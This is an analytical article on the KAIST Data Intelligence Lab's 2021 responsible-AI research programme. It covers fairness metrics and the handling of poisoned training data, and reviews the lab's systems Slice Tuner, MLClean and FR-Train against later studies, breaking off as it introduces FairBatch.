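# The KAIST Data Intelligence Lab on responsible AI across end-to-end machine learning

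## The 2021 paper and its argument

The Data Intelligence Lab is a research group at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea. It works on responsible AI, also called trustworthy AI, which aims to make machine learning accurate but also gives weight to qualities such as fairness, robustness and explainability. The lab usually does this by improving the data a model learns from. Steven Euijong Whang, who trained as a database researcher, has led the lab since its first students arrived in February 2018. In March 2021, he and three of those early students, Ki Hyun Tae, Yuji Roh and Geon Heo, set out the lab's research programme in a short paper.

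In *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning*, Whang, Tae and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should pursue aims such as fairness and robustness together (depth), at every stage from collecting data to running the finished model (breadth), and with tools that are easy to deploy (usability).

The emphasis on every stage of machine learning, rather than on the training algorithm alone, probably reflects Whang's work at Google Research. He was there from December 2012 to January 2018 and co-developed the data infrastructure of TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's platform for running machine learning in production. He also co-wrote a 2019 paper with four others on Google's system for checking the data that goes into its models. Hundreds of product teams relied on that system, which processed several petabytes of data a day, according to The Morning Paper's *Data validation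 for machine learning* (2019), a blog summary of the work. As Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, the software builds a statistical summary of each feature from earlier batches of data and raises an alert when a new batch departs from it. A person then decides whether the data or the summary is wrong.

Google also funded part of the later work. Whang held a Google AI Focused Research Award, the first in Asia, from October 2018 to September 2021. The 2021 paper acknowledges support from this award and from a programme of the National Research Foundation of Korea.

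The paper appeared on pages 79 to 91 of the March 2021 issue of the IEEE Data Engineering Bulletin (volume 44, number 1), according to KAIST's *Researcher Page*. The *Letter from the Special Issue Editor* (2021) gives the issue's theme as data validation for machine learning. It is a vision paper but a slightly retrospective one, because the lab had already published three of the five systems in it, and conferences had accepted the other two in January, as the Data Intelligence Lab's news page shows. The authors refer readers to those publications for detailed experimental results.

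### Stages, fairness and robustness

End-to-end machine learning has five stages. For a court that wants to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, data collection means gathering past cases, and data cleaning and validation means removing duplicate records and impossible ages. Model training comes next, then model evaluation, where developers measure how well the model predicts, overall and for particular groups. The last stage, model management and serving, covers keeping track of models and using them to answer live requests.

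US courts do use a program for this purpose, called COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it overestimated black defendants' risk of reoffending compared with that of white defendants. Whang and colleagues credit that report with popularising the study of fairness, which they define as not discriminating against users. They also call fairness subjective, and there are many competing definitions. Their definitions mostly concern a sensitive attribute, a feature such as race or gender that a system should not use to treat people unfairly.

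Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction, $Y$ for the true label and $Z$ for a sensitive attribute with two values. Demographic parity asks that both groups receive positive predictions at similar rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0) \approx P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1)$$

To turn this into a score, the authors divide each rate by the other and keep the smaller result:

$$DP = \min\left(\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1)},\ \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0)}\right)$$

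A score of 1 is perfect parity. Equalized odds applies the same test separately to people with the same true label, so for each label value $l$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0, Y=l) \approx P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1, Y=l)$$

Accuracy and fairness can conflict, as a toy example from the paper shows. Ten people, five white and five black, stand in a row ordered by a single feature. The six on the right reoffend; two of them are white and four are black. A classifier that draws its line between the fourth and fifth person classifies everyone correctly. It flags 40% of the white people and 80% of the black people, so its DP is 0.5. To reach a DP of 1 with the least loss of accuracy, the line has to move left, between the second and third person, and accuracy falls to 0.8.

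The two people in between are both white and neither reoffends, but the classifier now flags them as future offenders. The first classifier met equalized odds because it made no mistakes. The second does not, because it wrongly flags two of the three white people who don't reoffend but not the one black person who doesn't. The "fair" classifier is therefore fair by one definition and unfair by the other. The survey by Whang and colleagues adds a third criterion, predictive parity, under which a positive prediction must be equally reliable for each group. It also cites an impossibility result that no two of the three criteria can be fully satisfied together. A perfect classifier can escape this result, as the first one here does, but real classifiers make mistakes, so someone has to choose between the criteria.

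In the 2021 paper, robustness means resilience to training data that is noisy or poisoned, meaning deliberately corrupted. In label flipping, the simplest form of poisoning, an attacker changes a positive label to a negative one. The authors worry that tools such as Kaggle and Google Dataset Search make it easy to publish poisoned datasets, and that a company's web crawler may collect one without anyone noticing. Defenders can sanitize the data before training, or train the model in a way that keeps it accurate despite the poisoning. The paper does not cover attacks that use inputs designed to fool a finished model, which the word robustness often includes elsewhere in machine learning.

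### From biased data to joint tools

Whang and colleagues start by arguing that if the data favour one population, even the best fair training algorithm can remove only some of the resulting bias, so developers may need to address the root cause by collecting an unbiased dataset. They offer no proof or experiment for this step.

How far it holds depends on what is wrong with the data. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) describes two cases. In the first, a developer finds that a model performs badly for women with heart attacks, and it improves when she retrains it with more records of such women. In the second, her colleague is building a model to rate job applicants from their résumés, using scores that human assessors gave, and it rates women lower. He also collects many more examples of women, but nothing changes, because the problem is in the assessors' scores. Both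 faults lie in the data, so both cases fit the slogan about root causes, but only the first developer could fix hers by collecting more data. The second case also shows a problem with some of the measures. Equalized odds treats the label $Y$ as the truth about a person, so if the assessors were prejudiced, a model that copies their scores faithfully can pass.

The authors list fairness in data labelling among their open problems, and the lab later worked on it. They base their case for breadth on their claim about root causes. If bias enters with the data, they argue, support for fairness has to begin at collection and continue through the later stages.

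The paper develops its case for depth more fully, with a numerical example. In the same group of ten people, an attacker flips the labels of the fifth and seventh from positive to negative. A developer, unaware of the attack, trains a classifier for accuracy while requiring perfect demographic parity. The original fair line, between the second and third person, is now only 0.6 accurate on the corrupted labels. A line between the eighth and ninth person reaches 0.8 with the same perfect parity, so training selects it. But on people whose labels have not been flipped, the new classifier's accuracy is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the original fair classifier. The fairness score stays at 1 throughout. Whang and colleagues conclude that ignoring poisoning can make both accuracy and fairness worse. The example shows only the loss of accuracy, but that is arguably more worrying, because a developer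 watching the fairness score would have seen no sign of the problem.

The authors report that removing poisoned data first and then training for fairness does poorly in their tests. They explain that a tool built for one problem cannot easily tell poison from bias, so it tends to remove all of the suspect data or none of it. Whang and colleagues also point out in their survey that a method that discards noisy examples may remove too many from a group that had few to begin with.

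The authors give the least support for their case on usability. They argue that responsible AI is already hard to understand, so it should be as easy as possible to deploy, and that existing methods make developers either alter their training data or replace their training algorithm. This is sensible, but the paper contains no study of people trying to use the tools, and the evidence that they are easy to use is mostly a code sample.

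### What the five systems cover

Whang and colleagues list five main objectives of responsible AI: fairness, robustness, explainability, transparency and accountability. They work on the first two because they consider both closely tied to training data, and leave the other three out of scope for now. Their list does not include privacy.

The programme relies on five systems. Slice Tuner calculates how much new data to acquire for each part of a dataset. MLClean cleans data that may be dirty, biased and poisoned at once. FR-Train trains a model to be both fair and robust. FairBatch adjusts the mix of groups in each batch of training examples, and Slice Finder searches for parts of the data on which a trained model performs badly.

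| Stage | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Slice Tuner | none |
| Data cleaning and validation | MLClean | MLClean |
| Model training | FR-Train, FairBatch | FR-Train |
| Model evaluation | Slice Finder | none |
| Model management and serving | none | none |

(In the caption to their overview figure the authors place FairBatch under evaluation. Their text treats it as a training technique, which it is, and gives evaluation to Slice Finder.)

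Six of the ten cells have something in them, or six of twenty-five counting the full ambition of five objectives at five stages. The authors write that they have only scratched the surface, and they name most of the gaps themselves. Data acquisition needs a way to tell poisoned datasets from sound ones. Evaluation needs a way to judge whether a model is accurate enough despite poison in its training data. For serving, they can point only to solutions for single tasks, such as fairness in ranking. Depth was supposed to mean handling fairness and robustness together, and only two of the five systems, MLClean and FR-Train, do that.

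### How the programme changed

The survey, which the VLDB Journal published in July 2023, called the lab's approach data-centric AI, a term that was then becoming popular. Whang and colleagues write that the main goal of data-centric AI is to improve data preparation rather than the training algorithm. They repeat a complaint from industry that research institutions put 90% of their machine learning effort into algorithms and 10% into preparing data, although the time practitioners spend on each suggests the reverse. The survey still concentrates on fairness and robustness. Whang and colleagues mention privacy and explainability in the closing pages, as topics that data-centric AI should eventually cover.

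Whang gave a keynote at a workshop of the SIGMOD database conference in June 2024. In his abstract, on the GUIDE-AI Workshop's *Invited Speakers* page, he lists fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability, and calls supporting them all in one easy-to-use framework a "holy grail challenge". Privacy and explainability were new headings, and by then the lab had a paper on privacy and another on explainable clustering. He does not name transparency or accountability, which were on the 2021 list.

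Whang's 2025 talk at the DATAI Workshop, "Data-centric Responsible AI from General ML to LLMs", extended the subject to language models. In March 2026 the Data Intelligence Lab said its goal was to pioneer "Responsible/Trustworthy/Safe AI" in all of machine learning, including large language models, with a special interest in the same four objectives as the keynote. By December 2026 it had added physical AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Neither statement defines "Safe". The 2021 paper treats "responsible" and "trustworthy" as synonyms, so readers have to work out from the lab's papers whether "Safe" means anything different.

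### Is bias a data problem?

All this assumes that the trouble starts in the data. A month after the Bulletin issue, the journal Patterns published a paper that directly attacks that kind of premise. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at Google, rejects the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset and adds no harm of its own, though she does not deny that datasets are biased. She argues that some design choices are worse than others, and that changing them may be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. A summary by the research organisation FinRegLab, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), gives two of her examples: how long developers train a model, and whether they use differential privacy, a technique that protects individuals by adding noise. Either choice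 can change accuracy for groups that are scarce in the data.

Compression gives the cleanest test, because a developer can compress a finished model without touching the dataset. One method, quantization, stores the model's numbers with less precision. In *Explaining How Quantization Disparately Skews a Model*, Bellam and Kim (2025) found that it widens disparities between groups and harms minorities most, even where overall accuracy hardly changes. Another method, pruning, removes many of the model's weights. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) tested image models with between 80% and 99.5% of their weights removed and found a non-trivial rise in bias, for particular protected attributes, at 95% or more.

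Language models show something similar. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues, who tested 50 quantized models on 13 bias benchmarks and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Responses can switch in either direction, so the figure measures instability more than added bias. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dataset alone determines a model's bias.

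Bias can still come partly from the data. Pruned models tend to fail on unusual examples, which often come from marginalised groups because the dataset contains few examples of them. The data seem to have a lot to do with which groups lose accuracy, and the model's design seems to have a lot to do with how much they lose.

The lab can fairly reply that Whang and his co-authors never claimed that data explain everything. In 2021 they wrote that developers "may need" to go back to the root cause, and two of their five systems, FR-Train and FairBatch, act during training. Whang and colleagues go further in their survey, where they acknowledge that unfairness can involve factors outside the data and warn that repairing data before training may reach the root cause but does not guarantee a fairer model.

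The reply works better for FR-Train, which changes the model's training objective, than for FairBatch, which changes which examples the model trains on and how often. Such resampling is one of the data "fixes" that Hooker has in mind. In the passage reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), she writes that these fixes depend on knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the bias, and on having full labels for those features and for every proxy. A zip code, for example, is a proxy if a model can infer race from it.

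Most of the lab's 2021 systems depend on the first of these and on at least part of the second. FR-Train, FairBatch and MLClean's reweighting need to know each person's group, and Slice Tuner needs data that has already been divided into groups. Slice Finder comes closest to avoiding this requirement, since it searches for groups on which a model performs poorly, but it can only find groups that the recorded features describe. The methods the survey covers for cases where the sensitive attribute is missing all come from other researchers.

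None of the five systems addresses the choices that Hooker raises, such as training length or privacy noise. They also don't address compression, which developers often apply after training to make a model cheap enough to serve, and serving is the only empty row in the table.

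## Collecting and cleaning data

If bias comes from the data, a developer with a budget has to decide which data to buy, and more is not always better. Suppose an online app store has many purchase records from American customers and few from other customers. Adding more American records would do little for Americans and might make the model worse for everyone else. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021) describes a system that calculates how many new examples to buy for each slice, or subset of the data, such as European customers.

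### Slice Tuner

Slice Tuner aims at equalized error rates, a criterion under which a model should be wrong about equally often for each group:

$$P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid Z=0) \approx P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid Z=1)$$

Tae and Whang extend this to any number of slices, which need not involve a sensitive attribute. They replace the error rate with the model's loss, a number that grows as its predictions move away from the true labels. Their unfairness score is the average absolute difference between each slice's loss and the loss on the whole dataset. A score of zero means the model has the same loss on every slice, even if that loss is high.

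To choose purchases, the system needs a forecast of how each slice's loss would respond to more data. This forecast is called a learning curve, and Slice Tuner assumes that it follows a power law:

$$\text{loss} = b\,(|s|+d)^{-a}$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of examples in the slice, $d$ is the number to add, $b$ sets the height of the curve and $a$ sets how fast it falls. Earlier studies had found this shape in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. It tends to hold once a slice has more than a few tens of examples, until the curve flattens because more data can't remove the remaining errors.

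For each slice, the system trains models on random subsets of different sizes, measures each model's loss on held-out data and fits a curve through the points. Larger subsets get more weight because small ones give noisy results. With ten slices, ten subset sizes and five rounds of updates, this would take 500 training runs. Tae and Whang cut that to about 50 by shrinking all the slices together by the same percentage, so that each trained model gives a point for every curve. In their tests, this was 11 to 12 times faster, with similar results.

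Write $L_i$ for the loss that the curve predicts for slice $i$ once the developer has bought $d_i$ more examples. The purchase plan is then the solution to an optimization problem:

$$\min_{d_1,\dots,d_n}\ \sum_i L_i + \lambda \sum_i \max\left(0,\ \frac{L_i - A}{A}\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i d_i\,C(s_i) = B$$

The first sum is the total predicted loss. The second penalizes every slice whose predicted loss is above $A$, the current average across slices, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. $C(s_i)$ is the price of one example and $B$ is the budget. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best plan quickly. The first sum counts every slice equally, whatever its size, so small groups carry more weight than their share of the data even when $\lambda$ is zero.

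A hypothetical example illustrates the penalty's effect. Two slices have 100 examples each, and $b=2$ for both. The model learns the first slice quickly ($a=0.5$) and the second slowly ($a=0.25$). The budget covers 200 new examples, all at the same price.

| New examples (first, second) | Loss, first slice | Loss, second slice | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
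| 100, 100 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 55, 145 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0, 200 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

With $\lambda=0$, the best plan adds roughly 55 examples to the first slice and 145 to the second. With $\lambda=1$, the paper's default, all 200 go to the second slice. Compared with an equal split, the total loss hardly changes, but the gap falls from 0.39 to 0.28.

### Why the curves need refitting

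The slices aren't independent, although all this treats them as if they were. Tae and Whang checked this on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs that they divided by race and gender. They started with 50 photographs of white men and 300 of each other group, then added only photographs of white men. The model's loss rose for most of the other groups, but it fell for white women, whose photographs resemble those of white men. So buying data for one slice can invalidate the curves used to plan the other purchases. Curves fitted to small slices are also unreliable to begin with.

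Slice Tuner therefore acquires data in rounds and refits the curves between them. It limits how much each round can change the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest slice divided by that of the smallest. In the paper's example, the limit is 1, two slices have 10 examples each, and the solver proposes adding 10 and 40 more. That would raise the ratio from 1 to 2.5, so the system acquires only half of the proposed data, 5 and 20 examples, which brings the ratio to 2. It then refits the curves and solves again. Developers can keep the limit fixed or increase it each round. A fixed limit usually gives slightly better results but can take more rounds.

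The ratio takes little computation, but it is crude. It does not account for changes among the middle-sized slices or for similarity, which in the UTKFace test seemed to determine whether another group gained or lost. Tae and Whang list better estimates of this influence as future work.

### What Slice Tuner achieved

Tae and Whang used four datasets. For three, they simulated buying data by holding some of it back. For UTKFace, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, 4 cents per face found online. Finding a photograph of an Indian woman took 105 seconds on average, compared with 68 for a black man, so the system priced photographs of Indian women at about one and a half times those of black men.

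They compared Slice Tuner with two baselines: buying the same amount of data for every slice, and "water filling", which tops up the smaller slices until all are the same size. The two baselines are identical when the slices start out equal. The results below are for that case, with a budget of 3,000 (300 for the census data).

| Dataset | Loss, baselines | Loss, Slice Tuner | Unfairness, baselines | Unfairness, Slice Tuner |
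|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Mixed-MNIST (clothing and digits) | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| AdultCensus (incomes) | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

Slice Tuner does best on every dataset, but its lead is much larger on pictures of clothing than on data about people. For faces, the reported ranges for unfairness overlap. These are 2021 results with small models, and the comparison used $\lambda=0.1$, which puts little weight on fairness. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 cut unfairness from 0.160 to 0.112 but increased the loss from 0.284 to 0.317. At $\lambda=10$, five of the ten slices received no new data. On the census data, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference.

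The method also worked when the learning curves were poor. With only 30 examples per slice of Fashion-MNIST, it beat the baselines on loss (0.475 against 0.508) and on unfairness (0.259 against 0.302). Tae and Whang explain that the system only needs to identify which slices would gain more than others. This matters because real learning curves can be irregular. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for classification, has a finer resolution than its predecessor and reveals more curves that rise where they should fall, or that lack steadily diminishing returns. An irregular curve would not stop Slice Tuner's solver, because the fitted power law is convex regardless of the data, but the developer would buy the wrong data until the next refit.

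Wrong labels are probably a bigger worry. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) corrupted the labels of 15 datasets and trained 22 kinds of classifier on them. The best models were robust to random errors in up to 40% of labels. The researchers then confined the errors to one subgroup, such as poor people in a hypertension dataset, so that only about 7% of all labels were wrong. This cut the AUC of one neural network, ResNet, by 4.4% on average. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Other models looked stable while their fairness deteriorated badly.

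Slice Tuner does not correct prejudiced labels. Tae and Whang removed obvious mistakes from the crowdsourced face images by hand, but this would miss a prejudiced label that looks plausible. Buying more examples with the same prejudice would not help, just as it would not help with the assessors' scores for job applicants.

### MLClean

In the four-page workshop paper *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019) proposed MLClean, a system for repairing data that a developer already has. It combines three techniques that separate research communities had developed. Sanitization removes examples that look poisoned, cleaning fixes ordinary faults such as duplicates, and reweighting changes how much each example counts in training to balance the groups. The paper's example is a table used to predict who will have a high income.

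| Record | Name | Gender | Age | High income | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | M | 20 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | Joe | M | 20 | no | 1 |
| 3 | Joseph | M | 20 | no | 1 |
| 4 | Sally | F | 30 | yes | 1 |
| 5 | Sally | F | 40 | no | 1 |
| 6 | Sally | F | 300 | yes | 1 |

MLClean first groups similar records into clusters. Record 6 lists an impossible age of 300 and fits no cluster, so the system drops it. It then looks for duplicates only within each cluster, which saves many comparisons. It identifies Joe and Joseph as the same man and merges their records into one with a weight of 2. The two remaining Sallys are ten years apart in age, so their records stay separate. By weight, a third of the men and half of the women now have high incomes. Lowering the merged record's weight from 2 to 1 raises the men's rate to half as well, which satisfies demographic parity.

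Reweighting comes last because the other two steps change the balance it has to correct. It changes only the weights, so it cannot undo the cleaning. In the same table, a third of the men and two thirds of the women start with high incomes. If reweighting came first, it would raise John's weight from 1 to 4 to bring the men's rate up to two thirds. Removing the outlier and merging the duplicates would then leave the men's rate unchanged but lower the women's to half, so the reweighting would have to be repeated.

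Reweighting doesn't solve another problem in the table. Sally's age of 300 may be an attack or a typing error, and Tae and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between removing the record and correcting it affects the model. In this example, the choice also affects what fairness requires, because removing the record lowers the women's rate from 0.67 to 0.5. Correcting the age would have left it at 0.67, and the men's rate would have had to rise to match.

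Tae and colleagues tested MLClean with a linear model on the same census data, used to predict incomes, and on German Credit, a dataset about borrowers. They added duplicates and poisoned the data with a published attack. They measured fairness by the demographic parity ratio, which is ideally 1.

| Steps | Census: accuracy | Census: fairness | German Credit: accuracy | German Credit: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
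| None | 0.719 | 0.048 | 0.628 | 0.650 |
| Sanitize only | 0.791 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0.764 |
| Clean only | 0.719 | 0.048 | 0.585 | 0.718 |
| Reweight only | 0.731 | 0.400 | 0.614 | 1.005 |
| Reweight, sanitize, clean | 0.786 | 0.375 | 0.662 | 0.831 |
| Sanitize, clean, reweight | 0.780 | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.874 |
| MLClean | 0.780 | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.874 |

The order of the steps matters a great deal on the census data, where reweighting last nearly doubles the fairness score. MLClean combines sanitization and cleaning in one component, which makes it 2.2 to 2.5 times faster than running the same steps one after another but does not change the scores.

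On its own, removing duplicates changed nothing on the census data and lowered accuracy on German Credit. Tae and colleagues did not test sanitization followed by reweighting without this cleaning step in between, so the duplicates may hardly have mattered. They call the results preliminary and note that newer attacks can place poison so close to genuine data that nobody can tell the two apart. Whang and colleagues mention in the 2021 paper that the lab's later tests of sanitizing data and then training for fairness went badly. MLClean uses a similar sequence, but with reweighting instead of fair training.

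### Does cleaning make models fairer?

Tae and colleagues conclude that repairing the data is the best way to make a model both accurate and fair. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues later tested part of that claim in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2023), using five public datasets and the errors already in them. They applied standard automated repairs for missing values, outliers and suspected label errors, and trained 26,400 models to compare repaired data with unrepaired data. In most configurations, fairness did not change significantly. Where it did, it worsened more often than it improved for all three kinds of error.

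Guha and colleagues published an extended version in 2024, after fixing a bug in the benchmark software they had built their study on. The bug sometimes shuffled the results of different cleaning techniques, so the 2024 figures are safer to use. The numbers changed considerably between the two versions. For example, repairing labels improved accuracy in 90.5% of configurations in the 2023 version and in 61.9% in the 2024 version.

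The 2024 study measures fairness by predictive parity (positive predictions are equally reliable across groups) and equal opportunity (people who merit a positive prediction are equally likely to get one, whatever their group). The table shows the share of configurations in which each repair made fairness significantly worse or better, for groups defined by a single attribute such as sex.

| Repair | Predictive parity: worse | Predictive parity: better | Equal opportunity: worse | Equal opportunity: better |
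|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 22.2% | 30.6% | 37.0% | 14.8% |
| Outliers | 23.8% | 14.8% | 48.7% | 3.7% |
| Label errors | 47.6% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 81.0% |

Repairing outliers looks like a bad idea, especially as it also lowered accuracy in nearly half of the configurations. Whether the other two repairs help depends on the measure and on which groups are compared. When Guha and colleagues compared groups such as white men and black women, filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 51.9% of configurations and worsened it in only 5.6%. The label results come from just 21 configurations, and since nobody knows the true labels in these datasets, the researchers had to rely on a program's guesses about which recorded labels were wrong.

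The later study's results do not refute MLClean, because the designs differ too much. Tae and colleagues added duplicates and poisoned data, while Guha and colleagues added no errors and did not test either problem. More importantly, the later study measures how cleaning affects fairness without reweighting the data afterwards. Its results are a reasonable argument for including a reweighting step, as MLClean does, but they are harder to reconcile with the broader claim that cleaner data makes a model fairer.

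For missing values, the study also compares only filling gaps with deleting incomplete records, because most models can't handle gaps and the "unrepaired" training data left those records out. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) cites an earlier study by Fernando and colleagues that also found filling gaps more accurate but less fair than deletion. It describes other work in which reweighting offset the harm that missing values did to fairness, while slightly reducing accuracy, when the gaps were not random. That result is encouraging for MLClean's last step.

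The closest outside test of cleaning followed by a fairness correction is less encouraging. *Automated Data Error Cleaning Impact on Federated Learning Utility and Fairness* (Sudlow, Naline and Bouchenak, 2026) studied federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Across 21 cleaning methods and five datasets, cleaning made fairness worse in 41% to 52% of cases and better in 42% to 53%, depending on the measure.

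In one experiment, they also combined cleaning with an existing method for reducing bias. With that method alone, the gap between racial groups' rates of positive predictions was about 0.3 percentage points. Adding cleaning raised the gap to 3 to 4 points, regardless of the order of the cleaning steps, so cleaning left more bias than the method could remove.

This is one experiment with one simple model, and it didn't include poisoned or duplicate data. It also used Adult, the census dataset used for half of MLClean's evidence and one of Slice Tuner's four tests. Guha and colleagues think researchers should retire Adult. Its origins are unclear, and it was the only one of their five datasets on which every error detector flagged data from different groups at significantly different rates.

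Deliberate corruption is even harder for cleaning tools to handle. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) used a system called SAVAGE to plant systematic errors in datasets before automated cleaning. On a dataset about employees, when a quarter of the data could be corrupted, biased selection or wrong labels pushed the AUC below 0.45, worse than random guessing, for every cleaning technique tested. Missing values had to reach 50% to do similar damage. MLClean was tested against a single known attack, which is little evidence of how it would handle errors like these.

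In the 2024 study, Guha and colleagues looked at 40 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute, type of error and fairness measure. In 37 of them, at least one cleaning technique did not make fairness worse, and in 17, at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. Developers usually choose a technique by its accuracy, so to find one that doesn't make fairness worse, they would also have to measure fairness after each repair for the groups they care about.

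## Training for several objectives at once

Whang and colleagues use their ten-person example to argue that a developer can't deal with fairness and poisoning separately. The example first appeared in Roh, Lee and colleagues' *FR-Train* (2020), with loan applicants in place of defendants and men and women in place of black and white people. That version also includes a classifier that ignores fairness.

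| Trained for | Trained on | Accuracy on true labels | DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | true labels | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy and fairness | true labels | 0.8 | 1 |
| Accuracy | two labels flipped | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy and fairness | two labels flipped | 0.6 | 1 |

The attack lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 0.1 and the fair classifier's by 0.2. The fair classifier now rejects four loan applicants who would have repaid.

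DP doesn't fall in either case. Measured by equalized odds, the attack even narrows the fair classifier's largest gap between the groups from 67 percentage points to 25, because the classifier now approves half of the creditworthy women and a quarter of the creditworthy men.

Real data better support the broader claim by Whang and colleagues that poisoning can also harm fairness. When Roh and colleagues poisoned the census data, the accuracy of a method called Adversarial Debiasing fell from 0.767 to 0.563, and its DP fell from 0.850 to 0.755. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021), a separate paper, similarly describes two fairness methods that predicted less well and became less fair as the bias in the training labels grew.

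### FR-Train

FR-Train trains a classifier against two discriminators. The classifier predicts the label, such as whether an applicant will repay. A fairness discriminator learns to predict each person's group from the classifier's predictions alone. A robustness discriminator learns to distinguish training examples paired with the classifier's predictions from examples in a small clean dataset paired with their labels. The classifier learns to predict well while making both discriminators fail. If it has learned from poisoned labels, its predictions won't fit the clean labels, and the robustness discriminator can detect the mismatch.

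Roh and colleagues explain the design through mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Under exact demographic parity, the prediction reveals nothing about the group, so $I(Z;\hat{Y})=0$. They prove that this quantity equals the best score a discriminator can reach, plus a constant:

$$I(Z;\hat{Y}) = \max_{D}\ \sum_{z} P(Z=z)\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log D_z(\hat{Y}) \mid Z=z\right] + H(Z)$$

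Here $D_z(\hat{Y})$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to group $z$ after seeing the prediction, and the entropy $H(Z)$ measures how uncertain the group is beforehand. If the predictions carry no information about the group, the discriminator's best output is each group's share of the population. Its score is then $-H(Z)$, and adding $H(Z)$ gives a total of zero. A second theorem gives the corresponding result for robustness, with a record's origin (training data or clean data) in place of the group.

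Training then minimizes a weighted sum:

$$L_1 + \lambda_1 L_2 + \lambda_2 L_3$$

$L_1$ is the classifier's ordinary loss, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the mutual-information terms for fairness and robustness, and the developer sets the two weights. The robustness discriminator's output also reweights the training examples so that those that look clean count more. An untrained discriminator would give useless example weights, so they are meant to be used only once the discriminator performs at least as well as the classifier.

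Roh and colleagues tested FR-Train by flipping 10% of the training labels, all in one group, choosing the flips that would hurt accuracy most. They compared it with three fairness methods, used alone or after RML, a robust training method that also uses the clean dataset. The results are for models trained on the poisoned data and tested on clean data.

| Method | COMPAS: DP | COMPAS: accuracy | Census: DP | Census: accuracy |
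|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.454 | 0.631 | 0.189 | 0.819 |
| Fairness Constraints | 0.794 | 0.612 | 0.741 | 0.801 |
| Label Bias Correction | 0.838 | 0.671 | 0.760 | 0.792 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 0.813 | 0.570 | 0.755 | 0.563 |
| RML + Fairness Constraints | 0.560 | 0.645 | 0.821 | 0.780 |
| RML + Label Bias Correction | 0.869 | 0.646 | 0.762 | 0.788 |
| RML + Adversarial Debiasing | 0.820 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.647 |
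| FR-Train | 0.846 | 0.670 | 0.847 | 0.809 |

On the census data, FR-Train is the fairest method and the most accurate of those that aim at fairness. On COMPAS, it only ties with Label Bias Correction, which has no defence against poisoning. When Roh and colleagues repeated the FR-Train runs with ten random seeds, its averages on COMPAS were 0.827 for DP and 0.653 for accuracy, both below Label Bias Correction's single result. Whang and colleagues say that every other method had poor fairness or poor accuracy, which isn't true on COMPAS.

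The two-step results are also mixed. Running RML before Fairness Constraints made fairness much worse on COMPAS, but on the census data it raised DP from 0.741 to 0.821 with a small loss of accuracy.

Both uses of the robustness discriminator seem to improve accuracy. On poisoned COMPAS data, accuracy was 0.580 without the discriminator, 0.624 with it but without the reweighting, and 0.670 with the full system.

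The clean dataset is the difficult part. Roh and colleagues built one equal in size to 5% of the training data. They paid crowd workers 3 cents an answer to judge from a person's recorded features whether that person would reoffend or had a high income, then averaged up to 11 answers about each person. On COMPAS, the resulting labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression trained on the true labels, which was right 66% of the time, so roughly a third of the "clean" labels were probably wrong. FR-Train still worked surprisingly well with them. Using true labels instead raised DP from 0.846 to 0.899 and hardly changed accuracy. But if the workers share a prejudice about who reoffends, the robustness discriminator will pull the classifier towards that prejudice.

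Whang and colleagues say that one of FR-Train's limits is its need for clean data. They also want it to defend against attacks more sophisticated than label flipping and to train more stably. Adversarial training is notoriously unstable. To get FR-Train to work, its developers had to train the classifier first and freeze the fairness discriminator for the first few epochs (passes through the data).

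### FairBatch

FR-Train also requires a developer to replace an existing training algorithm with three competing models. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) requires a much smaller change. Most models learn from small batches of examples, which developers usually draw at random. FairBatch keeps the existing training algorithm and changes each group's share of the batch.

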